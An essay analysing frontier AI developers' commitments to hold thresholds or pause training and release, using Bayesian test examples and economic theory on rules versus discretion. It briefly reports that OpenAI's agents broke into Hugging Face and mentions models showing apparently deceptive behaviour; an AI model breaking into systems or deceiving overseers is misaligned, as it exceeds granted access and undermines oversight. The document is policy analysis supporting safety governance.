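# Commitments to Hold or Pause AI Deployment Thresholds Under Uncertainty

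## What developers promise when they promise to hold or pause

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, a growing number of these companies have published frontier safety frameworks, documents in which they name the model abilities they consider dangerous and set out what they will do when a model has one. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Many of the promises in these documents, such as running tests or writing reports, are a fairly small burden on the company. Promising to hold a danger threshold where it is, or to pause the training or release of a model that has crossed one, can be a much larger burden. The company makes both of these promises before it knows what its next model will be able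 to do, and it expects to learn things that will make it want to revise them.

### What is in a framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Nine contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises to add safeguards or pause. Anthropic, for example, set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other common concerns are cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. All twelve policies list safeguards for release, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. Eleven also cover protecting the model's weights, the numbers that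 make up the trained model, because a thief who copies the weights can remove the model's refusals.

A framework usually also names who decides. Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023), an internal Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. Leadership could also decide without the group, which had no power to "filibuster".

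### From a test result to a decision

Most frameworks work mainly through if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a worked example about weapons of mass destruction, in which the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person, in conversation, well enough that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. If a model can do that, the company may release it only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to reach them. A company that cannot do this should not release the model, or even keep it.

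Suppose a company wants to know which side of the threshold a partly trained model is on. The ideal experiment would give talented amateurs some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, and a laboratory version with a harmless pathogen is possible but slow and expensive. So companies mostly start with a test that is deliberately much easier than the real task, such as an exam in biology and chemistry. A model that cannot pass it is unlikely to be much help to someone building a weapon.

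A little arithmetic brings out what such an exam can and cannot settle. Beliefs come in degrees, and a degree of belief is a probability. To update a belief on evidence is to ask how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, how likely if it were false, and to shift the probability accordingly (the rule for doing this is Bayes' theorem). Say the company's staff start out 10% sure that the model has the dangerous ability. Say also that 95% of models with the ability would pass the exam, and 40% of models without it. These figures are invented. If the model fails, the probability of danger drops below 1%:

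0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.009

If it passes, the probability rises to about 21%:

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 0.21

A model that fails the test is almost certainly harmless, while one that passes has a one-in-five chance of being harmful.

What happens next depends on the trigger, meaning the evidence that counts, under the framework, as the threshold having been reached. The company could wait for proof. The Carnegie Endowment's example has a buffer instead, so that the "then" part applies once tests suggest that the ability is near. Either way the testers have to try hard, with good prompts, extra training and tools, because a half-hearted attempt makes a model look weaker than it is. (The opposite error happens too, when a model has memorised the answers.)

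Suppose the model's pass on the test sets off the trigger. A red team, a group whose job is to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get weapons advice out of the model. The company can count its release safeguards as sufficient if the red team fails, but must hold the release if it succeeds. If the company cannot yet protect the weights of a model this capable, it probably has to pause training too, since further training would produce a model it has promised not to store.

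In real cases, it has tended to be unclear whether a model crossed a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that more testing would show it had crossed a threshold. They applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

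### Three promises

Once a model's ability exceeds the threshold, a company that wants to carry on can raise the threshold, release the model anyway, or keep training. Ruling out each of these takes a separate promise, but people often treat the three promises as one.

A hold commitment is a promise to leave the threshold unchanged for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. A company breaks it by raising the threshold early, or by redefining the dangerous ability so that the model no longer has it, even if the company never releases anything. Such promises are very hard to find. METR found a clause on updating in all twelve frameworks, but none of the clauses it quotes sets a period during which the company cannot raise the threshold. Magic, which builds coding models, said it "may update this threshold upward" if public evidence shows that more proficient models are safe; its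 board must approve the change, with input from outside advisers. Microsoft allowed for scientific advances that "remove the need for existing requirements". These companies have promised to follow a procedure for changing the threshold, so they can raise it without breaking their promise as long as they follow that procedure.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to think the missing promise matters. It imagines the thresholds people would have written in 2020, such as a pause if an AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, and argues that models have since met or nearly met them all. No promise was broken, because nobody had committed to these thresholds. The imagined thresholds may have been bad ones, but a threshold that seems alarming in advance can also seem ordinary once models reach it, and a hold commitment is meant for that situation.

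A pause commitment is a promise to stop training, internal use or release when a trigger is met, until a stated condition is satisfied. Commitments covering release are more familiar. In 2023, OpenAI promised to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after mitigation, meaning with safeguards in place. A model that was dangerous without safeguards could therefore be released if they lowered its score enough, and OpenAI noted that restricting access to trusted parties might count as a safeguard. OpenAI would break this promise if it gave users a model that it had itself rated above "medium" after mitigation. Restricting use by its own engineers would require a separate promise.

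Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. xAI said it would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark, which someone with access to the benchmark could check. Google DeepMind relies on its own assessment that its safeguards have brought risk to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk". It is hard to see what would show that this condition had been broken, short of an admission by the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that such vagueness is widespread, so readers can hardly predict what a company will do or determine afterwards whether it kept its word.

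A promise to stop training applies earlier, before there is a product. In 2023, OpenAI promised to develop a model further only if its risk after mitigation was "high" or below, with an exception for work that makes the model safer. OpenAI would break this promise if it judged a model "critical" and then continued training that made it more capable. Anthropic promised to pause training on any model as capable as one that already required stronger security, until that security was in place. It withdrew the promise in 2026. Magic's promise has an unusual trigger. If its models pass certain benchmark scores before the company has built proper tests for dangerous abilities, it will halt development until the tests exist.

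Each pause also needs a resumption condition that states what must be shown before it ends and who judges this. The published conditions give little detail. Microsoft would pause "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". The second version of OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at the "critical" level "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet the required standard. This could mean that the halt ends when OpenAI has the safeguards, or when it has only written down what they would be. Another passage of the framework, which requires safeguards during development, supports the stricter reading, but a company under pressure might prefer the looser one.

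By METR's count, six of the twelve companies set conditions for halting both release and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for halting release alone, Magic and NVIDIA for halting development alone, and Cohere sets neither. These conditions constrain a company little without some limit on moving the threshold. A company that raised the threshold whenever it was about to be reached could truthfully report that it had never broken a pause commitment.

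### How far to believe a promise

Credibility is the probability an observer assigns to a developer keeping its promise when doing so requires a sacrifice. That condition matters because every developer keeps its promise to pause while no model is near a threshold, so the observer learns almost nothing from it.

These promises are hard for outsiders to judge because the company has private information, meaning facts that outsiders lack. The company has seen its test results and knows how well its safeguards work. Its leaders also have a better idea than any outsider of how much revenue they would give up before they found a reason to go ahead. An outsider has to infer all this from what the company does.

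The inference uses the same rule as the exam example, again with invented numbers. An observer might think a company's leaders are equally likely to be firm, and accept losses to pause, or soft, and refuse. Credibility is then 50%. Suppose the company delays a release by two weeks for extra tests. If firm leaders would do that nine times in ten and soft ones six times in ten, since a short delay makes good publicity, credibility rises to 60%. If the delay instead causes the company to lose a large contract to a rival, and firm leaders would still accept it nine times in ten but soft ones only once in ten, credibility rises to 90%. An act is strong evidence to the extent that firm and soft leaders would behave differently.

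### From the first frameworks to 2026

According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI the second that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 and Magic in July. These early frameworks were openly provisional. OpenAI called its risk levels "speculative" and expected to keep refining them. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Google DeepMind listed possible safeguards but would decide case by case which to use at each threshold.

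On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. A note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the thresholds. In the strongest clause, which covers training as well as release, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

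The text also includes a caveat near the top that, because the science is changing, the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", in which case they will give their reasons in public. The caveat applies to every numbered commitment, including the one not to develop or deploy. Each company sets its own thresholds, so a signatory that raised one and explained why would arguably have kept to the letter of what it signed. The Seoul commitments therefore contain a promise to pause but no promise to hold thresholds where they are. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* immediately raised doubts, asking in its headline whether the companies would stick to the promise and quoting researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who wanted regulators to have the power to block releases.

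Four more companies signed later. The easiest promise in the text, to publish a framework, came due first. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish one, including all three Chinese companies. That count is slightly harsh, because METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists only six companies with nothing, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

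Still, the idea spread quickly. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) recorded that at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, over half of them that year. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compares the twelve. They cover similar risks but commit to different responses. At the highest level of its scale, Meta promises to stop development, while NVIDIA requires a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee. Unlike the aviation and nuclear power industries, the companies rarely state a threshold as a quantity of risk. There are no standardised external audits, so outsiders have had little chance to check compliance. The report concludes that the effectiveness of the frameworks is uncertain, which seems right given that few situations had by then required companies to keep their more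 demanding promises.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The same day, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the framework that contains the threshold. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI also paused some of its training that year. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release.

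A company that rewrites its rules as a model approaches a threshold may be fixing a rule that the evidence has shown to be bad, or it may be escaping a promise that has become hard to keep. Outsiders may be unable to tell which, and the company's leaders may not be sure themselves. Adopting common thresholds across developers will not remove this difficulty. In December 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on capability, with proof of adequate safeguards before a model passes each one. They wanted the limits to be adjustable as confidence in safety techniques grows, and they left open who would enforce them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A limit that can never change will eventually be in the wrong place, but a developer is not constrained by a limit it can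 change at will. Developers therefore need a way to make promises that bind them even when keeping those promises hurts, but that can be revised when the evidence shows the threshold was wrong.

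## Why bind a later decision at all

A developer that has promised nothing can wait until its model is finished, look at the test results, and then decide. It will know more then than it would have known when writing a framework, so an earlier promise seems to add only the risk of being stuck with a bad rule. Many economists used to think similarly that a clever and well-meaning government does best with full discretion to decide each case as it arises.

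### Plans that nobody wants to carry out

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this view can be wrong even when the government is well-meaning and knows exactly what its policies will do. In one of their examples, society would be best off if nobody built houses on a flood plain. The government could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees there, and anyone who believed this would build elsewhere. But once houses exist, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams. The government chose correctly given the situation it faced, but still got the outcome it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

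Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but if a government always allowed this, there would soon be few new inventions.

This is time inconsistency, the situation in which the plan that is best to announce today is no longer the one its author wants to carry out later. It arises because people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. Write S for social value, x₁ for what people do today and π₂ for tomorrow's policy. The full effect of changing tomorrow's policy is then

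(effect of π₂ on S with x₁ fixed) + (effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S)

Someone choosing the policy today would count both terms, but someone choosing it tomorrow would count only the first, because x₁ is by then in the past. The two choices agree only if the second term is zero, which means that people ignore the future policy or that what they do makes no difference to society. Kydland and Prescott stress that even a policymaker who weighs the whole future faces this problem, so shortsightedness is not the cause. A conflict of interest isn't necessary either, since Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the result holds even in a society of identical households.

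The best-known application is inflation. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2004), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, use a version simple enough to work by hand. Unemployment equals its natural rate plus expected inflation minus actual inflation, so a central bank can lower unemployment by creating more inflation than people expected. Society's loss is half the sum of the squares of unemployment and inflation. With a natural rate of 5% (an invented figure), the loss is 12.5 if the bank promises zero inflation, people believe it, and the bank keeps its word. But once people have set their wages on that belief, the bank can cut the loss to 6.25 by creating 2.5% inflation. People understand this and expect more inflation. Their expectations settle only at 5%, where the bank no longer gains by going higher. Unemployment is then back at 5%, inflation is also 5%, and the loss is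 25, twice what it would have been if the bank had been unable to break its promise.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, draw the general conclusion that a bank cannot keep surprising people who understand its incentives. It ends up with the inflation and without the benefit, so an enforced rule improves matters. (They also show that concern for reputation can partly replace enforcement.)

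Binding a later decision does not require a rigid rule. Kydland and Prescott note that a plan can allow for uncertainty by making each action depend on what people will be able to observe. An if-then commitment is such a plan. It fixes in advance the response to a condition without predicting whether that condition will be met.

### Pressure when the model is finished

While a company trains an AI model, customers sign contracts for it, investors count on its revenue, and other firms design products around it. If they expect the company to release the model whatever the tests show, they will depend on it more heavily, and withholding it after a worrying result will hurt more people. Customers who believed a pause commitment would have kept a second supplier or written the possibility of delay into the contract, which would make it easier for the company to pause.

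The company's leaders may also change their priorities. A year before release, they may sincerely think that a one-in-ten chance of disaster is far too high. Once the model is finished, the board is expecting a release and a rival's launch is in the news, they may find reasons to accept that risk. This is closer to the problem of someone who plans to save and then spends, and it can happen even if nobody outside the company had any expectations.

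Both routes lead leaders to release models they would earlier have held back. The argument is weaker for AI than for central banks, because outsiders can measure inflation but can only guess how much commercial pressure affects a particular release. It gives a reason to expect trouble but no estimate of how much.

Existing frameworks offer limited protection. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981), a companion paper by Barro and Gordon, describes discretion as the kind of rule that guarantees nothing about future behaviour. By that standard, several published promises are close to discretion. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on whether they commit the company to halt development if its safeguards prove insufficient. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant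 system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable", a promise that would be hard to break because "may" does not require a shutdown. Regulators face a similar choice of wording. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) explains that specific rules typically leave a regulator much less discretion than broad principles do.

### Gaining by giving up a choice

Besides guarding against one's own later decisions, binding oneself can change how other people behave. The economist Thomas Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had this idea as a graduate student. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) stated it as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

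Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer can insist that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so his claim has become true. The buyer has gained by making one of his own options worse, because the seller can now only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

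A chief executive is in a similar position when her largest customer threatens to leave unless a model arrives this month. The customer has good reason to keep pushing if she can approve the release herself, but little reason if the model must first pass a test she cannot waive. Schelling describes a comparable case in which an agent's directors have authorised him to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months.

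He also saw how such arrangements fail. The seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that if the house sells for $16,000 the third person will collect nothing. The bet has then only moved the negotiation to someone else. A developer whose board can quickly amend the framework has the same problem, because investors who cannot persuade the chief executive will turn to the directors. Making the bet with many people would help, since buying them all off is expensive, and so would making it with a partner whose business depends on never renegotiating. If the promiser stakes only its reputation, both the promise and the outcome have to be public, which is difficult for a company that keeps its test results private.

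Binding can also go too far. If buyer and seller each commit to a price the other cannot accept, there is no sale. A single developer can create the same problem by making two promises that conflict. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers a developer that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and also finish by a deadline. The developer may pause once for safety research. The paper finds that lowering the total risk is not enough, because the risk in some month after the pause may still exceed the ceiling. In some cases, any pause long enough to prevent this makes the developer miss the deadline.

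### One release, three policies

A simple example with invented numbers helps show when a binding rule is worth having. Suppose releasing an AI model brings society 1 unit of benefit, and a catastrophe does 10 units of harm. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the average net benefit of release is 1 − 10p, so release is right when p is below 0.1. Before testing, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, so only a quarter of models are safe enough to release.

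Under a blanket pause, the company never releases anything. Society gets 0.

Under discretion, the company learns p exactly and then decides. Commercial pressure gives it a private gain t from releasing, on top of the value to society, so it releases when 1 + t − 10p is above zero. This happens when p is below (1 + t)/10. With t = 1, for example, the company releases any model with less than a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. (A company with no private gain that ignored half of the harm would make exactly the same choices.) To find the average value to society, add up 1 − 10p over the models the company releases. Spreading a total probability of 1 over a range of 0.4 gives a density of 2.5, so the value is

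2.5 × ∫₀^((1+t)/10) (1 − 10p) dp = 0.125 × (1 − t²)

The formula holds up to t = 3, where the company releases everything. Without pressure, discretion is worth 0.125, the most any policy could achieve. Its value falls to zero at t = 1, so discretion beats a blanket pause only when t is below 1, where the company's private gain is smaller than the value of the release to society.

The third policy is a test-based rule. The company releases a model if it passes a fixed test and withholds it otherwise, whatever its leaders think. Suppose the test passes 90% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones, regardless of how safe or unsafe they are. Safe models make up a quarter of the total and are worth 0.5 each on average, so releasing all of them would contribute 0.125. Unsafe models make up three quarters and are worth −1.5 each on average, so releasing all of them would contribute −1.125. The rule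 is therefore worth

0.9 × 0.125 − 0.05 × 1.125 ≈ 0.056

The rule's value, 0.056, is less than half the 0.125 that an unpressured company would achieve through discretion, because the test blocks some good models and lets through some bad ones, and the rule makes no use of what the company knows. But the rule's value does not fall as pressure, t, rises. The value of discretion is 0.125 × (1 − t²), so the rule does better once t exceeds about 0.74.

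The rule's value is very sensitive to how often the test passes unsafe models, since there are many of them and each does a lot of damage. If the test still passed 90% of safe models but passed a share q of unsafe ones, the rule would be worth 0.1125 − 1.125q. When q is above 10%, this is negative, and even a rule that looks scientific would be worse for society than a blanket pause because it would let too many unsafe models through.

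These results depend on how dangerous models tend to be. If p ranged only from 0 to 0.2, the average model would break even, and releasing everything would do no worse than a blanket pause. The test-based rule would be worth about 0.21 and would overtake discretion earlier, at t of about 0.39. A blanket pause can be justified only if the typical model is too dangerous to release, or if waiting has some value of its own, which this calculation leaves out.

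The test-based rule as described obliges the company to release any model that passes, even one that its own leaders think is dangerous. Real pause commitments forbid release in some cases and leave the company free to hold back in the others. If the test works as a veto like this, the company still releases every safe model that passes, but withholds unsafe models that pass but that it does not want to release. The value becomes 0.1125 − 0.00625t². The table compares the policies at different levels of pressure.

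| Private gain t | Blanket pause | Discretion | Test-based rule | Test as a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.106 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.375 | 0.056 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The veto beats discretion once t is above about 0.32. Below that, it does only slightly worse, because its only drawback is blocking a tenth of the safe models. It also works better with a poor test. At t = 1, the veto is better than a blanket pause as long as the test passes fewer than 90% of unsafe models. At t = 3, where the company's own judgement filters out nothing, that limit falls back to 10%.

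A fee could in principle do better than any of these. If the company had to pay exactly t for every release, the fee would cancel out the pressure, and the company would release only the safe models. Athey and colleagues mention a similar result for central bankers who care about their pay, along with the objection that such contracts are hard to write and, at best, rarely used. For an AI developer, somebody would have to know t and have the power to collect it.

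### How much choice to leave

The veto does well because it removes the choices most likely to be wrong and leaves the rest to someone with better information. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) work out when such an arrangement is the best available. They consider a person who expects to be tempted to overspend, but also to have real needs that only she can observe. She can rule out some choices in advance. Ruling out all but one would protect her from temptation, but leave her unable to respond to a real need.

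The same mathematics applies to a government that overvalues public spending. Citizens want it to maximise θU(g) + W(c), where g is public spending, c is private consumption, U and W measure the benefit from each, and θ is the need for public services, which only the government observes. The government instead maximises θU(g)/β + W(c), with β below 1. A smaller β means a stronger bias.

When the government asks for a moderate amount of spending, it might be exaggerating a small need, but an unbiased government with a larger need would ask for the same amount. Citizens cannot tell these cases apart, so they have a reason to allow the request. But some requests are larger than any real need could justify, and forbidding those does no harm. It turns out to be worth setting the cap a little lower than that, even though this also restricts some honest requests.

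Amador and colleagues prove that a simple cap, with complete freedom below it, is optimal if and only if a condition on the distribution of needs is met. With F the probability that the need is below θ, and f the density, the quantity

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

must never fall as θ rises towards the level where the cap starts to bind. In practice this means that large needs must not become rare too abruptly. If the government overvalues spending by a quarter (β = 0.8), the density may fall by up to 6% for each 1% rise in need. Many ordinary distributions qualify. Where the condition fails, a better scheme exists that also removes some of the options below the cap.

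Suppose the need, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The optimal cap then binds once θ exceeds 2β/(2 − β). It binds in a third of cases for a government that overvalues spending by a quarter, and in two thirds for one that overvalues it twofold.

*Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, by Ambrus and Egorov, corrects two of the original paper's propositions. It shows that the best scheme sometimes includes "money burning", a pure waste of resources attached to a choice so that only someone with a real need will make it. The corrections concern the original paper's general claims about optimal schemes, which come before its condition for a simple cap.

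Athey and colleagues ask the same question about a central bank that knows something about the economy that the public does not. If the bank had no special knowledge, they argue, there would be nothing to gain from discretion, since society could work out the best policy itself. With special knowledge, the best arrangement could have been very complicated, with the bank's freedom this year depending on everything it had claimed in earlier years. They find that, under fairly standard conditions, it is just a cap on inflation, the same every year. The bank chooses freely below the cap. (They set aside rare emergencies, for which everyone agrees that an escape clause is needed.)

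In the version that Athey and colleagues published in 2005, the best cap gets lower as time inconsistency becomes more severe relative to the importance of the private information. If the inconsistency is severe and the information unimportant, the bank should have no discretion. In their worked example, the bank's private information could put the least harmful rate of inflation anywhere from −4% to 4%, with equal likelihood, and the temptation is measured by the natural rate of unemployment. When the temptation is zero, the bank should have complete freedom. At 1.5, the best cap binds half the time, and from 4 upwards the bank should have no choice.

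For a developer, these results favour a fixed limit with freedom to be more cautious than the limit requires. They also suggest asking a company that wants more flexibility what it knows that outsiders cannot check, and whether this knowledge is worth more than the damage that pressure could do. Amador and colleagues add that if outsiders could verify the need for flexibility, there would be no trade-off, because the rule could specify the right action for every case. Tests that outsiders can verify therefore weaken the case for discretion.

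### Which assumptions fail for AI developers

Both theorems assume that the decision-maker has good private information. A central bank may know more than the public about the economy, but a developer often does not know how dangerous its own model is. The three-policy model favors discretion by letting the company learn p exactly. A company with only a rough idea of p would make mistakes even without pressure, so a rule would start to outperform discretion sooner.

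The theorems also assume that whoever sets the cap knows how the private information is distributed and how strong the temptation is. Nobody has a reliable distribution for the dangers of models that do not yet exist. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies how to delegate a decision without one. The best rule it finds always allows a default action. It also allows a further range of actions, but only if the agent's request for discretion is approved, which happens at random with a fixed probability. The range starts some distance from the default, so small departures are never allowed. Random approval is hard to imagine in a safety framework, but a ban on small departures seems practical.

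Another approach is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret means how far a policy falls short of the best one in hindsight. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divides computing power between safety research and other uses this way, before anyone knows how productive the safety research will be. In the release model, if t could be anything from 0 to 3, the worst-case regret is about 1.06 for discretion, 0.125 for a blanket pause, 0.07 for the test-based rule and 0.01 for the veto, so someone who knows only the limits of the pressure should choose the veto.

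Rare but enormous benefits would be a reason against a cap. Amador and colleagues' case for a cap assumes that there is a largest possible need. They note that if needs have no upper limit, and very large ones are common enough, complete freedom can be best. A developer might argue that its next model could be so valuable that no cap should apply to it. But the harm from a model could also be extreme, and a theorem about needs does not determine how to weigh that harm against the benefits.

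Athey and colleagues also assume that the bank's private information in one period is unrelated to its information in the next. But what a developer learns about one model usually applies to the next, which may share its data, design and weaknesses. Halac and Yared's extension of the analysis of biased governments to persistent shocks is closer to the developer's situation. When information persists, there is less reason to expect that the best limit won't depend on the past. A company's record of warnings and false alarms might reasonably affect how much freedom it gets.

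An AI release can be partial, though it can look like a yes-or-no decision compared with inflation or spending, which can take any value. A company can release a model to a few trusted users or leave out the most dangerous features, and a cap can then apply to how widely it offers the model.

Developers' practice differs from the theory most seriously in enforcement. In the theorems, society legislates an inflation cap, or a person locks her savings away before temptation arrives, and nobody can undo the commitment afterwards. AI developers mostly set their own limits and keep the power to change them. They may also set these limits when they are already under pressure, with one model on sale and the next in training, so the limits can reflect the bias they are meant to control.

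## Setting a trigger when the evidence is uncertain

The release policies compared above assume that the company either learns exactly how dangerous its model is or uses a test with known error rates. Real developers have conflicting results, and the trigger is the rule for turning those results into a yes-or-no decision. Two companies can publish the same capability threshold and behave very differently, because one waits for proof that its model has crossed the threshold and the other acts on suspicion.

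### Proof of danger or proof of safety

A company can act when the evidence shows that its model has crossed the threshold (a proof-of-danger trigger), or act unless the evidence shows that the model has not (a proof-of-safety trigger). When the results are unclear, a company with a proof-of-danger trigger releases the model without extra safeguards, and the public bears the risk that the model has crossed the threshold. With a proof-of-safety trigger, the company adds safeguards or withholds the model, and it and its customers bear the burden of precautions that may be unnecessary.

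Anthropic chose proof of safety. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even if outsiders later improved it by ordinary means. If it could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A footnote accepts that Anthropic might spend a substantial period unable to clear models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold either. (Version 3.0 replaced this policy in February 2026, after Anthropic had found its thresholds ambiguous in practice.)

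The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is less definite. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have crossed the real threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then find that the model has crossed it, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory work. The group bases its finding on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The framework does not settle whether to treat the threshold as crossed when doubt remains, although OpenAI has repeatedly acted when it could not rule out a crossing.

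Each kind of trigger needs its own kind of test. In the system card (safety report) released with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, like the easy biology and chemistry exam described earlier, from rule-in tests, which show that a model has the ability and usually involve trials with people. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. A company that acted only on rule-in evidence might never act, simply because it never ran the trials.

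If a company has to act only when there is proof of danger, it can avoid acting by testing less. Requiring proof of safety instead gives it a reason to test well, but also a reason to accept weak evidence, so the standard of proof has to be set beforehand. Anthropic's policy had four parts: a map of the likely threats, tests with an explanation of their results, serious attempts to draw out the relevant ability from a model without safety training, and a forecast of how much the results would improve before the next round of tests.

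### A worked example

Suppose that releasing a model gains 1 unit if the model is below the threshold and loses 10 if it is above. If p is the probability that it is above, release is worth on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p

This is positive when p is below 1 in 11, or 9.1%. (The bar was 10% in the earlier release model because a catastrophe there did not cancel the benefit of 1.)

The company has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. Its staff start out 30% sure that the model is dangerous. If the test clears the model, the probability falls to

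0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.087

At 8.7%, the model is just below the threshold, so the company should release it. If the staff had started at 35%, the same result would have left them at 10.7%, and the company should hold the model back. Above a starting probability of about 31%, the company should hold the model back even if the test raises no alarm. Below 1.2%, release is worthwhile even if the test raises an alarm, because most alarms would be false. The test can therefore change the decision only when the starting probability is between 1.2% and about 31%.

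Developers publish their thresholds and many of their tests, but not how likely they thought it was, before testing, that a model was dangerous. Outsiders couldn't check whether 30% or 35% was the honest estimate, and leaders who want to release a model can do so by persuading themselves that the figure is slightly lower. A company can prevent this by promising to act whenever the alarm goes off, whatever anyone believed beforehand, but it then has to ignore other evidence that may be good.

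Using the same figures, suppose that 30 of 100 models are dangerous and that proof means being 95% sure. An alarm raises the probability of danger to only 77%, so a company that waits for proof of danger releases all 100 models, including the 30 dangerous ones. A clear result raises the probability of safety to only 91%, so a company that waits for proof of safety releases none of them, not even the 70 safe ones.

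| Trigger | Dangerous models released | Safe models withheld | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of danger | 30 | 0 | −230 |
| The test's alarm | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| No proof of safety | 0 | 70 | 0 |

Demanding proof of safety blocks 70 good models but does only 3 units worse than following the test, while demanding proof of danger does 233 units worse. The gap is wide because a mistaken release does ten times the damage of a mistaken refusal and because dangerous models are common in this example. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, proof of danger would come out slightly ahead, at 89 units against 87.

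The test would no longer be good enough if the stakes were higher. If a dangerous release lost 100 units, the bar would fall to about a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. To bring a model from 30% to below that, the test would have to catch 98% of dangerous models while still clearing 90% of safe ones. Nobody has shown that a test for dangerous capabilities is that accurate.

Instead of withholding a model, a company can often release it with safeguards. Suppose these reduce the benefit by a tenth, through refused requests and slower service, and prevent nine tenths of the harm. Release with safeguards is then worth 0.9(1 − p) − p. This is better than unprotected release once p exceeds 1.1%, and better than withholding the model until p reaches 47%. Safeguards are therefore justified at a very low level of suspicion, but a pause requires a much higher level, which depends on how well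 the safeguards work. If they prevent only half of the harm, the company should withhold the model once p exceeds about 15%.

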